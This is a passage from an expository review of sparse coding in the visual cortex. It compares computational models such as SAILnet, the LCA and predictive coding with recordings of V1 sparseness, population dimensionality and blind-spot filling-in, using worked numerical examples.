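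The middle rule subtracts only the unit's own contribution to the pixel, nᵢQᵢₖ, whereas Olshausen and Field's rule subtracts the full reconstruction. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that the two rules approximately agree, averaged over several images, when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated. Under those conditions, the other units contribute little, on average, to the pixels an active unit represents. Sparseness therefore lets a synapse learn a cooperative code using only information available at that synapse, a benefit unrelated to energy or memory.

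After training on 16 × 16 patches, SAILnet represented each patch with about 75 spikes. Zylberberg and colleagues could recover a recognisable but imperfect copy of the patch by adding up the receptive fields. Units whose fields overlapped strongly had learned to strongly inhibit each other, a pattern that the LCA has to assume. The fitted shapes of SAILnet's fields covered the whole range of the macaque fields in the comparison, including blobs. However, the comparison used only the 116 of 250 recorded macaque fields for which the fitting procedure worked, so it did not test the odder shapes. Covering the same range is also a weaker result than matching the proportion of each shape.

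SAILnet is still far from a realistic model of cortex. It receives pixels as continuous numbers instead of spikes, its neurons have no noise, and it alternates between separate phases of inference and learning, although nobody knows what would make a real neuron switch. Its units also excite later stages while directly inhibiting their neighbours. Cortical neurons generally do one or the other (Dale's law), and one excitatory cell suppresses another by exciting an inhibitory cell that connects to it.

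### Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells

Zhu and Rozell (2012), in *Biologically realistic excitatory and inhibitory cell properties*, modelled sparse coding in a network that included inhibitory cells. Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, went further by starting from the biology instead of a cost function. They simulated 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spiking neurons, with input spikes from 512 relay neurons, half of which signalled light and half dark. Every synapse changed strength according to the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it connected. Two slower mechanisms kept the network stable. One adjusted each neuron's threshold to bring its firing rate towards a target, and the other capped the total strength of its synapses.

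After 120,000 presentations of natural image patches, Gabor functions (striped patches) fitted the receptive fields of 369 of the 400 excitatory neurons well. The fields were broadly similar in shape to those of cats and macaques, though some shapes found in the animals were missing. Excitatory neurons received their strongest inhibition from inhibitory neurons with similar receptive fields, which received their strongest excitation from similar excitatory neurons. These connections let an excitatory neuron suppress others like it, as sparse coding requires, without breaking Dale's law. Excitation and inhibition also rose and fell together within each neuron, with inhibition following 2 to 3 milliseconds behind. This balance usually held the voltage just below the firing threshold, so each neuron fired only occasionally.

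Ruslim and colleagues describe the sparseness as emergent because no term in the model rewards it, but they did set a low target rate for excitatory neurons of 2 spikes per second, or 0.8 spikes per 400-millisecond image. Neurons that fired at random at that rate, whatever the image, would still have a sparseness of about 0.56 on the measure used. The trained network reached 0.90 for an example image, so most of its neurons were much quieter than a few others. When the team raised the target rate, up to 20 spikes per second, sparseness fell and receptive fields became more alike. The learning rules determine which neurons fire, but the low firing rate that makes the code so sparse is an assumption of the model.

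The model leaves out the layout of the cortex. Every neuron in the model connects to every other, whereas real V1 neurons connect mostly to particular partners and, in cats and monkeys, are arranged in orderly maps of preferred orientation. The model's input images don't move. Its excitatory neurons have only weak connections with one another, because stronger ones easily make the activity run out of control.

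### Effects of context

If cells compete, a stimulus should be able to change a cell's response without driving that cell. Physiologists have recorded many such effects in V1. In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell (2013) repeated the classic experiments on an LCA with a four-times overcomplete dictionary learned from natural scenes, using the same settings throughout.

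Some V1 cells show end-stopping: they respond more as a bar in their preferred orientation lengthens, then less once it extends past their receptive field. In the model, a unit's match to the bar stops growing when the bar fills its field, but inhibition keeps rising. This inhibition comes mainly from units whose fields overlap with the first unit's and lie along the same line, and which describe the longer bar better. They silence the first unit for the same reason that d₁ is silenced in the three-atom example, where another atom fits the whole input.

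Similar competition may explain why a large grating often suppresses a cell more than a small one, and why a surrounding grating suppresses it most at the cell's preferred orientation. Units that prefer that orientation overlap more with the target cell. The model also reproduces the finding that a cell's orientation tuning stays about equally narrow as contrast rises. If a cell only applied a fixed threshold to its match, it would become less selective, because at high contrast even badly oriented gratings would exceed the threshold.

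The direction of these effects is right more often than their size:

| Effect | Measure | Animals | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best grating size is larger at low contrast | size at low contrast ÷ size at high | 2.3 in one study | 1.16 |
| Some surrounds increase the response | response with surround ÷ without | 1.44 at high contrast, 1.71 at low | 1.15 at high contrast, 1.31 at low |
| A second grating at right angles reduces the response | response with second grating ÷ without | 0.71 at high contrast, 0.11 at low | 0.95 at high contrast, 0.59 at low |

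Zhu and Rozell call the gap in the last row small, although at low contrast the second grating removed 89% of the response in cats and only 41% in the model. They suggest that the gap arises because the model lacks contrast saturation, the levelling off of real cells' responses at high contrast.

The model is better at reproducing how common surround suppression is. In one set of cat recordings, most cells showed little suppression and a minority showed a lot, and the model's units have a similar distribution. But Zhu and Rozell got this match by running the network for only 25 small time steps, about a thirtieth of a second, on each frame of a moving grating. When they let it settle completely, far too many units were completely suppressed. The network therefore resembles V1 better before it settles on the sparse code than after, which counts in favour of the LCA as a mechanism and somewhat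 against the idea that V1 reaches the minimum of this cost function.

### Subtraction, prediction and division

Other theories, such as predictive coding, explain many of the same effects. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed predictive coding for the visual cortex in 1999. In their model, a higher layer sends down a prediction of its input, and the lower layer passes up only the error. In *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, Lian and Burkitt (2025) show that predictive coding is mathematically the same as sparse coding when it has two layers, a linear prediction and atoms of fixed length.

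The three-atom example shows why. At equilibrium the reconstruction is (0.54, 0.72), which leaves an error of (0.06, 0.08). Matching this error against d₁ and d₂ gives 0.06 and 0.08, exactly the states that inhibition produced in the LCA. Subtracting the other units' contributions one by one gives the same result as subtracting the whole reconstruction from the input before matching. But the first method needs inhibition within a layer, while the second needs neurons that signal errors and connections that carry predictions back to them. The responses of the coding units alone can't show which circuit produced them.

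Divisive normalisation, which David Heeger proposed for V1 in 1992, divides instead of subtracting:

rᵢ = γbᵢⁿ / (ρⁿ + Σⱼ bⱼⁿ)

Here rᵢ is the response, and the sum pools the matches of many neurons. As contrast rises, the response levels off because the denominator grows along with the numerator. For a single neuron with γ = 3, ρ = 2 and n = 2, inputs of 2, 4 and 8 give responses of 1.5, 2.4 and 2.8.

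Lian and Burkitt show that a single sparse coding unit can give exactly the same responses if its penalty has the right shape. At equilibrium, the slope of the penalty equals the input minus the response, so it must be 0.5, 1.6 and 5.2 at those three responses. With many neurons, the equivalent penalty no longer has a simple formula, because each response depends on the other neurons' weights. Lian and Burkitt therefore designed a penalty whose slope rises gently at first and then steeply. A network trained with it on natural images learned striped receptive fields, and its responses levelled off at high contrast, as many cat cells' responses do.

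This fills the most obvious gap in Zhu and Rozell's model, but only by using a penalty to build in saturation. When Lian and Burkitt removed the penalty after training, responses no longer levelled off. This shows that saturation is compatible with learning a sparse code, not that sparse coding predicts it. Divisive normalisation, by contrast, describes responses well but has no rule for learning the receptive fields. Lian and Burkitt's network still lacks spikes and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells.

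### Beyond the overlap of receptive fields

The LCA's inhibition depends on overlap, so two units with separate receptive fields have no direct effect on each other. In *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, however, Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019) point out that in real V1, surrounds as far as 12 degrees of visual angle away can change a cell's response (a fist held at arm's length covers about 10 degrees). They conclude that Zhu and Rozell's mechanism can explain only the small part of the evidence that involves small surrounds close to the receptive field. Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that their image patches were too small to test long-range effects. They suggest that a distant unit might affect a target indirectly, by inhibiting an intermediate unit that inhibits the target.

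Capparelli and colleagues instead changed the model of the image so that an atom at one place can help to predict atoms at another, because a contour that passes through one patch often continues in the next. The network learns these relations from pairs of neighbouring patches and stores them in long-range connections. Each location has two populations of units. The local image drives one, and the other combines that population's output with signals from neighbouring locations. The learned connections mostly link units with similar preferred orientations, as long horizontal fibres in V1 do, and the network reproduces several of the main context effects. This is a more plausible account of the effects of distant surrounds, but besides sparseness and competition, it requires the network to learn which patterns tend to occur together across a scene.

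### Competition between real neurons

A model's responses can match those of real cells without establishing that the cells compete as the model requires. More informative experiments activate some cells and measure the effect on others. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition* reports that, in the area of cortex that processes whisker touch, inhibition silences some neurons that can still improve perception when experimenters activate them. In the same experiments, stimulating selected excitatory neurons suppressed other excitatory neurons nearby, and touching the whiskers at the same time sharply weakened the response to the stimulation. This is good evidence that neurons compete through inhibition, but it doesn't show that the inhibition depends on how much their receptive fields overlap, as explaining away requires.

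*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* comes closer to that in the visual cortex. The experimenters activated SST cells, a class of inhibitory neurons, whose preferred orientation either matched the stimulus or differed from it. When it matched, the excitatory neurons that carried the most information about orientation responded more distinctly to orientations 45 degrees apart, while their average activity stayed the same. The experimenters call this consistent with explaining away, and it is hard to attribute to inhibition that simply reduces all activity. But they activated the inhibitory cells artificially, so the result shows what the circuit can do with such a signal, not how often natural images produce one.

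## How sparse is activity in the visual cortex?

If V1 cells compete to account for an image, only a few of them should respond strongly to any one scene. Recordings can test this, but finding few active cells would not settle whether the cortex optimises sparseness, with learning and inhibition pushing its activity towards the sparsest code that still describes the image. It also would not settle whether single cells are readable, meaning that someone could name the pattern a cell stands for and predict its responses from that description.

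### Stimuli larger than the receptive field

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed the animals short films that imitated a cell's input as the eyes move over a photograph, and varied the size of the visible patch. When the patch covered only the receptive field, average lifetime sparseness S, measured across the frames of the film, was 0.41. It rose to 0.52, 0.61 and 0.62 when the patch was two, three and four times the diameter of the receptive field.

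The added surroundings suppressed the cells' responses about 4.5 times as often as they enhanced them, and made different cells' responses less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each cell's responses to a film as a list of numbers and measured the angle between pairs of lists. The angle is 0° if two cells respond to the same frames in the same proportions, and 90° if they never respond to the same frame. Adding the surroundings raised the mean angle from 51° to 67°. Both effects are expected if cells compete, since a larger image activates more cells that can suppress the ones being recorded.

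The increase in sparseness with patch size is more certain than the level of sparseness. V1 cells often fire a burst when the eyes land on a new spot and then quieten, which concentrates their activity in a few frames. Averaging the responses over each simulated pause of the eyes lowered S to 0.23 for the smallest patch and 0.45 for the largest. In 22 cells, random sequences of gratings gave about the same S as the films, so this level of sparseness doesn't depend on natural scenes. That weakens the paper's conclusion that V1's code matches the sparse structure of natural scenes.

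*Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reports that larger natural stimuli have the same effect in cats, but perhaps only in excitatory cells. Earlier work cited in the paper found the opposite effect in inhibitory cells, as one would expect if those cells deliver the suppression.

### Counting the cells that respond to an image

Researchers use two-photon calcium imaging to measure how many cells respond to the same picture. They make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell spikes. They film hundreds of these cells at once through a microscope.

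Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, used this method on layer 2, near the surface of the cortex, in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys 2,250 patches of natural photographs, three times each, and measured 1,225 cells in one monkey and 982 in the other. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that cell's highest response to any image. By this standard, an image strongly activated an average of 6.0 cells in the first monkey (0.49%) and 4.1 in the second (0.42%).

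An average cell responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second. In each monkey, this average must equal the average share of cells that responded strongly to an image, because both equal the total number of strong responses divided by the number of pairs of cells and images. The close match is therefore not evidence, as Tang and colleagues take it to be, that population sparseness and lifetime sparseness go together.

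To test how much information the strongest responses carry, the team built a simple classifier to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen. Using all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. When the team set all but the strongest 0.5% of responses to zero, accuracy fell by about half, to 28% and 21%. Removing only those strongest responses also cut accuracy by about half.

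The strongest responses therefore carry a disproportionate amount of the information, but not all of it. Accuracy fell almost to zero without the top 5% of responses, yet the classifier needed the top 40% in one monkey and the top 30% in the other to reach 99% of its full accuracy. The result also depends slightly on how responses are ranked. This analysis ranked them by absolute size, which favours cells that generally respond strongly. When the team ranked them relative to each cell's peak, the classifier needed the top 1.5% to reach half its full accuracy.

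Yoshida and Ohki (2020) found a similar figure in mice using a different criterion. In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, they showed 200 natural images while imaging several hundred V1 cells at a time, and counted any statistically reliable response above a small minimum size. A typical image activated 2.5% of the cells, but 85% of the cells responded to at least one image. Each of these responsive cells responded to about five or six images on average. Weak recordings don't explain the low figure, because a grating drifting in one direction activated 12.5% of the same cells.

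Yoshida and Ohki then rebuilt each image from the cells' activity, using a weighted sum of striped patches. About 20 cells were enough for the best reconstruction, and adding the cells that had not responded made it worse. Even the best reconstructions were rough, with a typical pixel correlation of only 0.33 with the original image, and almost all their accuracy was in coarse detail. The set of active cells varied a lot between showings of the same image, but the reconstructions varied much less. The correlation between a single showing and the average across showings was 0.40 for the cells' activity and 0.85 for the reconstructions. Cells with partly overlapping receptive fields were active on different showings, so they could substitute for one another.

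Weak responses were useful in the monkey study but harmful in the mouse study, probably because the tasks differ. Small differences in weak responses can help a classifier tell 2,250 known images apart. In a reconstruction, random activity in a cell that isn't responding to the image adds that cell's pattern where it doesn't belong. Yoshida and Ohki suggest that later neurons would work best by collecting activity only from highly responsive cells. But the experimenters identified those cells by averaging responses over at least 12 showings, while an animal has to act on a single showing.

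*Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse* (Buchan, 2019) lists unreliable responses and anaesthesia among the factors that can make activity look sparse. Both apply to the main mouse recordings, which came from anaesthetised animals. But in awake mice, a small number of cells was again enough to reconstruct an image.

### Cells that one pattern excites and another suppresses

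All these counts treat a cell as either responding or not. But many cells in the visual cortex fire steadily even without a pattern to look at, and can signal by firing less. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded spikes from macaque V1 and from V4, a later visual area whose cells prefer more complex features, such as curves, textures and combinations of colours. For each neuron they trained a "digital twin", an artificial network that predicts the neuron's response to an image. They used the twins to estimate responses to 1.2 million photographs, far more than any animal could view during an experiment.

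Karantzas and colleagues sorted cells by the skewness of these predicted responses. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and high when most responses are weak and a few are very strong. The team called a cell non-sparse if its skewness was below 2. Of the cells they analysed, 315 of 443 in V1 (71%) and 168 of 205 in V4 (82%) were non-sparse. They chose this cutoff for convenience, since skewness varies continuously from cell to cell.

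A typical non-sparse cell fires at a moderate rate while the monkey looks at a grey screen. One kind of pattern raises the rate, another lowers it, and most images produce a rate somewhere in between. The suppression is specific, in that the ten photographs that most suppressed a given cell resembled one another about as closely as the ten that most excited it. Patterns that excited one cell often suppressed others, even in a different monkey. V1 and two neighbouring areas of the mouse cortex showed the same arrangement.

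Some suppression is expected, because a simple cell with a raised baseline should fire less when light and dark are swapped in its preferred pattern. A negative coefficient in Olshausen and Field's model corresponds to this case. But the suppressive patterns in V1 also differed from the excitatory ones in orientation, stripe width and texture. In simulation, neither a standard simple cell nor a standard complex cell reproduced these differences.

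Most of this evidence comes from the digital twins, which the team checked against recorded responses to images not used to train them. For non-sparse cells, the image with the lowest predicted response usually brought the recorded rate below baseline. The twins were less accurate at predicting sparseness. Predicted and recorded skewness had a correlation of 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, so the shares of non-sparse cells are approximate, and the label on any one cell is even less certain.

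### How both sets of results can be right

The main studies used different standards as well as different recordings:

| Study | Cells | Method | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinje and Gallant | 61, macaque V1 | electrode | S across film frames | 0.62 with large patches |
| Tang and colleagues | 2,207, macaque V1, layer 2 | calcium imaging | above half of the cell's own peak | 0.4–0.5% of cells per image |
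| Yoshida and Ohki | 12,755, mouse V1 | calcium imaging | reliable response above a minimum size | 2.5% of cells per image |
| Karantzas and colleagues | 443, macaque V1 | probe with 32 contacts | skewness below 2 | 71% of cells non-sparse |

How sparse a cell seems depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a cell's responses to natural images follow an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and responses become rarer by a constant factor with each equal increase in strength. Its S is 0.5, which is moderate, and its skewness is 2, on the border of non-sparse. If an experimenter shows it 2,250 images, it will exceed half its own peak for only about 2% of them, which sounds very sparse. With 75 images the figure would be about 10%, because a smaller set is less likely to include an image that evokes an exceptionally strong response, so the peak is lower. The monkey cells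 in layer 2 averaged 0.5%, a quarter of the hypothetical cell's figure for 2,250 images, so they are more selective than it is. But much of the apparent gap between "0.5% active" and "71% non-sparse" comes from the difference between the two definitions.

The methods also favour different cells. Tang and colleagues note that calcium imaging misses responses at low firing rates, below about 10 spikes per second. A cell that fires at 5 spikes per second at rest, rises to 9 for one pattern and drops to 1 for another could look silent. Their half-peak standard avoids errors from these missed responses, but it can't reveal them. They also located cells by looking for spots that brightened in response to an image, so their total would leave out any cell that never responded. Including such cells would make the percentages even lower.

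Electrodes can detect small changes in a cell's firing rate, but an experimenter can isolate a cell only if it fires often enough to be noticed. Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, point out that classical single-cell recordings therefore favoured highly responsive cells. According to Barth and Poulet's 2012 review, *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, less biased methods have since shown that a minority of cortical neurons produce most of the spikes. Electrode samples probably contain too many of these active neurons.

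Karantzas and colleagues also dropped cells whose digital twins predicted their responses poorly, keeping 98% of the V1 cells but only 52% of the V4 cells. The twins' accuracy had little relation to skewness, so this probably didn't remove sparse cells more often than others, but the V4 figure still describes only about half the sample.

Sparseness also depends on depth in the cortex. The monkey imaging covered a thin sheet less than a fifth of a millimetre below the surface, while the probes that found the non-sparse cells passed through the cortex from top to bottom. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, compared layers directly. They recorded 217 V1 cells in macaques, first when a picture appeared in front of a monkey's steady gaze and then as the monkey looked around it freely. Lifetime sparseness was significantly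 higher during free viewing, but only in the upper layers. The share of all cells that responded rose from 53% to 86%. A single figure for how sparse V1 is can't capture both the greater selectivity of upper-layer cells and the larger share of cells responding.

Strong responses to natural images are therefore rare in V1, at least in the upper layers, while weaker changes in firing, including decreases, are common. The population as a whole looks less sparse if these weaker changes are counted. They probably should be, to some extent, because the classifier for the monkey data reached its full accuracy only when it used many of the weaker responses.

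### Does the cortex optimise sparseness?

Nobody knows how sparse an optimal code for V1 would be, so measuring sparseness at one moment can't show whether V1 is optimised for it. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, instead looked at how sparseness changes. They trained a sparse coding model on photographs and found that its activity became sparser as it learned, and less sparse when they weakened the connections through which its units compete. If V1 works the same way, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience, and less sparse under an anaesthetic that disrupts connections within the cortex.

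Both predictions failed. Sparseness fell with age in 15 ferrets watching a film, which ranged from about 29 days old, when their eyes open, to 151 days old, when they are adults. The rank correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness and −0.75 for population sparseness. In three adult rats, sparseness rose with the dose of isoflurane, a common anaesthetic.

Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that a sparse coding model can also become less sparse as it learns. In SAILnet, the spiking model with adjustable thresholds, the target firing rate largely sets the final level of sparseness. If the network starts with high thresholds and strong inhibition, almost no units fire at first and sparseness falls as the thresholds adapt, whereas it rises if the network starts with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions end at nearly the same level and learn receptive fields like those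 of macaques. Even Olshausen and Field's program becomes less sparse if its first atoms are very faint. A faint atom needs a large coefficient, which the penalty discourages, so few units are active until the atoms grow.

The reply shows that the ferret data don't refute sparse coding. Whether young ferrets start out with unusually high thresholds or strong inhibition would still have to be measured. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because if sparseness can rise or fall during learning, the direction of change is no longer a test. Another reason not to expect a steady rise is that sparse coding optimizes accuracy as well as sparseness, so a cortex that learns to represent finer detail could become less sparse while still improving on the combined objective.

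Starting conditions can't explain the rat result, since those animals were adults. Background firing might explain part of it. Suppose a cell fires at 4, 4, 4 and 12 spikes per second for four images. Its S is 0.33. If an anaesthetic removes a steady background of 4 spikes per second, the rates become 0, 0, 0 and 8, and S rises to 1, although the cell distinguishes the images no better. Berkes and colleagues found that isoflurane reduced background activity. But they also counted the units below a threshold set from the cells' own rates. Uniform shifts in rate don't affect this count, and it rose too. The result therefore still poses a problem for the view that competition between cells makes waking activity as sparse as possible, though it rests on three animals and on the assumption that isoflurane mainly disrupts connections within the cortex.

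Correlations between cells are better evidence for sparse coding than sparseness alone. In anaesthetised cats watching natural films, Zhu and colleagues found that firing rates across V1 cells followed a nearly exponential distribution, as a sparse coding circuit predicted. A control model without competition, in which each unit filtered the image and applied a simple nonlinear function, also produced this distribution. But real cells with overlapping receptive fields had only weakly correlated responses, which the sparse coding circuit reproduced and the control did not. This supports competition between cells, though the data came from only two recording sessions. The rearing experiments that Hunt and colleagues collected also fit sparse coding models, but they concern the patterns cells prefer, not how sparse the activity is.

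Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, dispute the reasons for expecting an optimum. They argue that sparse codes generalise less well to new situations, a serious handicap in a complex world. Földiák rates sparse and dense codes as equally good at generalising. The disagreement depends partly on whether similar items share active units, which sparseness alone doesn't determine. Spanne and Jörntell also argue that other features of real circuits, such as inhibitory cells and synapses that stay silent until needed, can provide the fast learning and large memory usually credited to sparse codes. If so, those benefits are no reason to think that evolution favoured sparseness. Their abstract calls the experimental support for sparse coding questionable, but in Lund University's announcement Jörntell calls the earlier findings wrong. That is hard to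 maintain about activity in layer 2 now that researchers have counted active cells there. Their arguments still count against the claim that the brain optimises sparseness.

### The dimensions of population activity

Another approach is to measure how many independent patterns of activity the whole population produces. For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons in awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images, and split the activity into principal components. The variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the second had half the variance of the first and the tenth had a tenth. Under this rule, the first ten of 2,800 components hold only about a third of the variance, and the rest is spread across the other 2,790. This 1/n relationship persisted when the researchers removed the corresponding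 regularity from the images.

Later analyses find that the activity has many dimensions, but disagree about how quickly the variance of the later components falls. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) uses methods designed to separate signal from noise and finds that this variance falls faster than 1/n, so the activity has substantially fewer dimensions than the original analysis suggested. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) reanalyses the mouse data with a different technique and estimates about 150 dimensions. The estimate is only about 15 for a random set of 32 images, so it depends heavily on how varied the images are. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a decline close to 1/n in macaques, but from only 166 neurons.

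High-dimensional activity fits a sparse code well, because different images then activate different sets of cells. It isn't evidence for one. Suppose four cells each respond to a different one of four images. Once the average is removed, their activity varies equally along three dimensions. Now take three cells with these responses to the same images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
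| Cell A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Their activity also varies equally along three dimensions, although each cell responds to half the images. Principal components describe directions in the activity of the population, and their number does not depend on how the population divides those directions among its cells.

The 1/n rule can also be explained without sparseness. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the variance fell off much more slowly, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in activity. On their account, the cortex encodes as much detail as it can while keeping the code smooth. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, dispute that such sensitivity is a problem, and prove that a large population of cells can still code well despite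 it. They instead derive the rule as the best trade-off between energy and information. Their explanation resembles Barlow's economy of impulses, but it doesn't require most cells to be silent.

Large populations also seem to hold information that a few active cells could not. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) analyses recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice as they viewed gratings that differed in orientation by at most four degrees. Information about these differences kept growing as the analysis included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Telling gratings apart is a much narrower task than representing a natural scene, so this doesn't contradict the finding that 20 cells can roughly reconstruct an image. But it suggests that the number of cells a later area should read from depends on how fine a distinction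 the animal has to make.

### Reading single cells

A V1 cell that responds to few images may still be hard to describe. Some cells look easy to describe, such as one that Tang and colleagues recorded. It responded best when its receptive field covered the lower rim of a cat's eye in a photograph, and tests with artificial shapes confirmed that it preferred that curve. Yoshida and Ohki modelled each mouse cell as a weighted sum of striped patches followed by a nonlinear step. The model's predictions had correlations above 0.8 with the recorded responses in their two example cells, but the typical correlation across all 12,755 cells was 0.21. Noise in the recordings lowers these correlations, and a better model would raise them, but a short list of striped patches is clearly not a good description of the average cell.

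Physiologists traditionally describe a cell by the stimulus that drives it most, but for a non-sparse cell that omits the feature that suppresses it. Karantzas and colleagues tested how well the two extremes together describe cells in V4. For each cell, they scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to its most exciting image and its most suppressive one, and tried to predict the digital twin's responses from those two scores. The scores explained 23% of the variance for non-sparse cells and 13% for sparse ones, compared with 4% and 2% when the scores were based on random images. The two extremes therefore left most of the variance unexplained, although the test is somewhat unfair to sparse cells because a linear prediction suits gradual responses better than rare, strong ones.

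*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* reports that the main components of population activity in mouse V1, which are patterns shared by many cells, carry visual information far more reliably than single neurons do. Both classical models and deep networks predicted these components more than 25% better than they predicted single cells. Pooling many cells averages out some of their noise, which may explain part of the advantage. But if the rest reflects how V1 organises information, then single neurons, even if they fire sparsely, are not the easiest units in the cortex to interpret.

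## Why does the brain fill in detail that the eye did not receive?

People see lines and surfaces where the eye sent no matching signal, and some V1 cells respond to them. Vision scientists call this filling-in. A model that represents an image with a few patterns should do something similar, because a pattern often extends beyond the part the eye received. Filling-in also lets experimenters distinguish between a cell's input from the eye and its input from other cells, which is hard with ordinary images.

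### Blind spots, illusory edges and hidden objects

The optic nerve leaves each eye through a patch of retina with no light-sensitive cells, which creates a blind spot. Urale, Puckett and colleagues (2022), in *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot*, measured it in nine people. On average it was 5.2 degrees wide and 6.1 degrees high, about half the width of a fist at arm's length. It lay about 16 degrees to the side of where the person was looking. Normally the other eye covers the gap, but even with one eye shut, people see no hole, and a line that crosses the blind spot looks unbroken.

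Illusory contours are edges that people see where the image has none. In the best-known example, the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs each have a wedge missing, and the wedges line up as the corners of a triangle. Most people see a sharp-edged white triangle lying on top of the discs, although the paper between the discs is equally white on both sides of each edge. Unlike in the blind spot, the eye receives light from these blank areas.

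Objects also hide parts of other objects. Someone who sees a dog behind a picket fence takes the visible strips to be parts of one dog but doesn't see the hidden parts. *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* (2020) calls this amodal completion, in contrast to modal completion, in which people report seeing the missing features. Brain activity can therefore carry information about a hidden part without making the person see it.

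*A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* (Weil and Rees, 2011) describes two main theories. In the symbolic theory, the brain ignores the gap and labels the region as more of whatever surrounds it, so the matching place in V1 contains no representation of the filled-in region. In the isomorphic theory, the visual cortex represents the filled-in region point for point. Experimenters know which cells to examine to compare the theories because V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field.

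### Inference with missing pixels

Sparse coding needs only one change to handle a gap, which is to count the reconstruction error only at the pixels that the eye received:

E = ½ Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₖ|), with the first sum over seen pixels only

The penalty still applies to every coefficient, but the error between the reconstruction x̂ and the image is measured only at the pixels that were seen. At an unseen pixel, the model's estimate is whatever value the chosen atoms produce there.

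Suppose an image has three pixels in a row, λ is 0.1 and the model has four atoms. Three of the atoms are single pixels. The fourth is a bar across all three pixels, and since it also has length 1, its value at each pixel is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The two outer pixels have brightness 1 and the middle one is unseen. If the model uses the two outer single-pixel atoms, the penalty shrinks each coefficient to 0.9, and the objective is 0.01 for the error plus 0.18 for the coefficients, or 0.19. If it uses the bar alone, the best coefficient is 1.58, which rebuilds the outer pixels at 0.91 and gives an objective of about 0.17. The model uses the bar because its objective is lower, and because the bar has the same value at every pixel, the model also predicts 0.91 in the middle.

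If the eye does see the middle pixel and it is dark, at 0, the bar would cause a large error there. The optimal code therefore gives each outer atom a coefficient of 0.87 and the bar only 0.05, and the prediction for the middle falls to 0.03. The model thus treats a missing pixel very differently from one observed to be dark. *Stronger perceptual filling-in* reports a difference in the same direction in people, whose filling-in is stronger in the blind spot than across artificial gaps in the image.

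The bar's unit also responds in a strongly nonlinear way. When the middle pixel is unseen and only one of the side pixels is bright, a single-pixel atom accounts for the image and the bar's coefficient is 0. When both side pixels are bright, the coefficient is 1.58. A model with a squared penalty would also fill in the middle, but its coefficients would be weighted sums of the seen pixels, so its response to both bright pixels would equal the sum of its responses to each one alone.

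The detail the model fills in depends on its dictionary. It predicts a continuous bar because the dictionary has an atom for a continuous bar and none for a broken one. With an extra atom for two bright pixels separated by a dark one, (0.71, 0, 0.71), the cost would drop to 0.14 and the prediction for the middle pixel would be 0. Sparseness only favors short descriptions, and the atoms available in a learned dictionary depend on which patterns were common in the training images.

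### Does V1 respond inside the blind spot?

Masayuki Matsumoto and Hidehiko Komatsu tested monkeys with a bar that had one end fixed outside the blind spot and the other end moving across it. Raman and Sarkar (2016), in *Predictive Coding*, describe the response of a typical cell in the deep layers of V1, in the region that represents the blind spot. The response stayed low and constant while the moving end was inside the blind spot. When the end came out on the far side, which is when the bar starts to look complete, the response rose sharply and exceeded the sum of the responses to the pieces of the bar on either side.

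The unit for the three-pixel bar behaves this way, and the cells' receptive fields were suitably shaped for it because they extended beyond the blind spot. The result rules out filling-in by a simple weighted sum. But a cell that fires only when its total input crosses a threshold could show the same jump, so the result isn't specific evidence for a sparse prior.

Raman and Sarkar built a larger model of the same experiment. Its V1 layer had nine groups of 64 units, with each group covering 12 × 12 pixels, and its V2 layer had 169 units covering the whole 30 × 30 patch. V2 is next to V1 and is one of the main areas that receive its output. They trained the network on photographs with a sparse prior, then created a blind spot by switching off the error signals from the middle 8 × 8 pixels, which has the same effect as leaving those pixels out of the objective function. They trained the network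 first because the real cells also respond to the other eye and could learn normally from its input.

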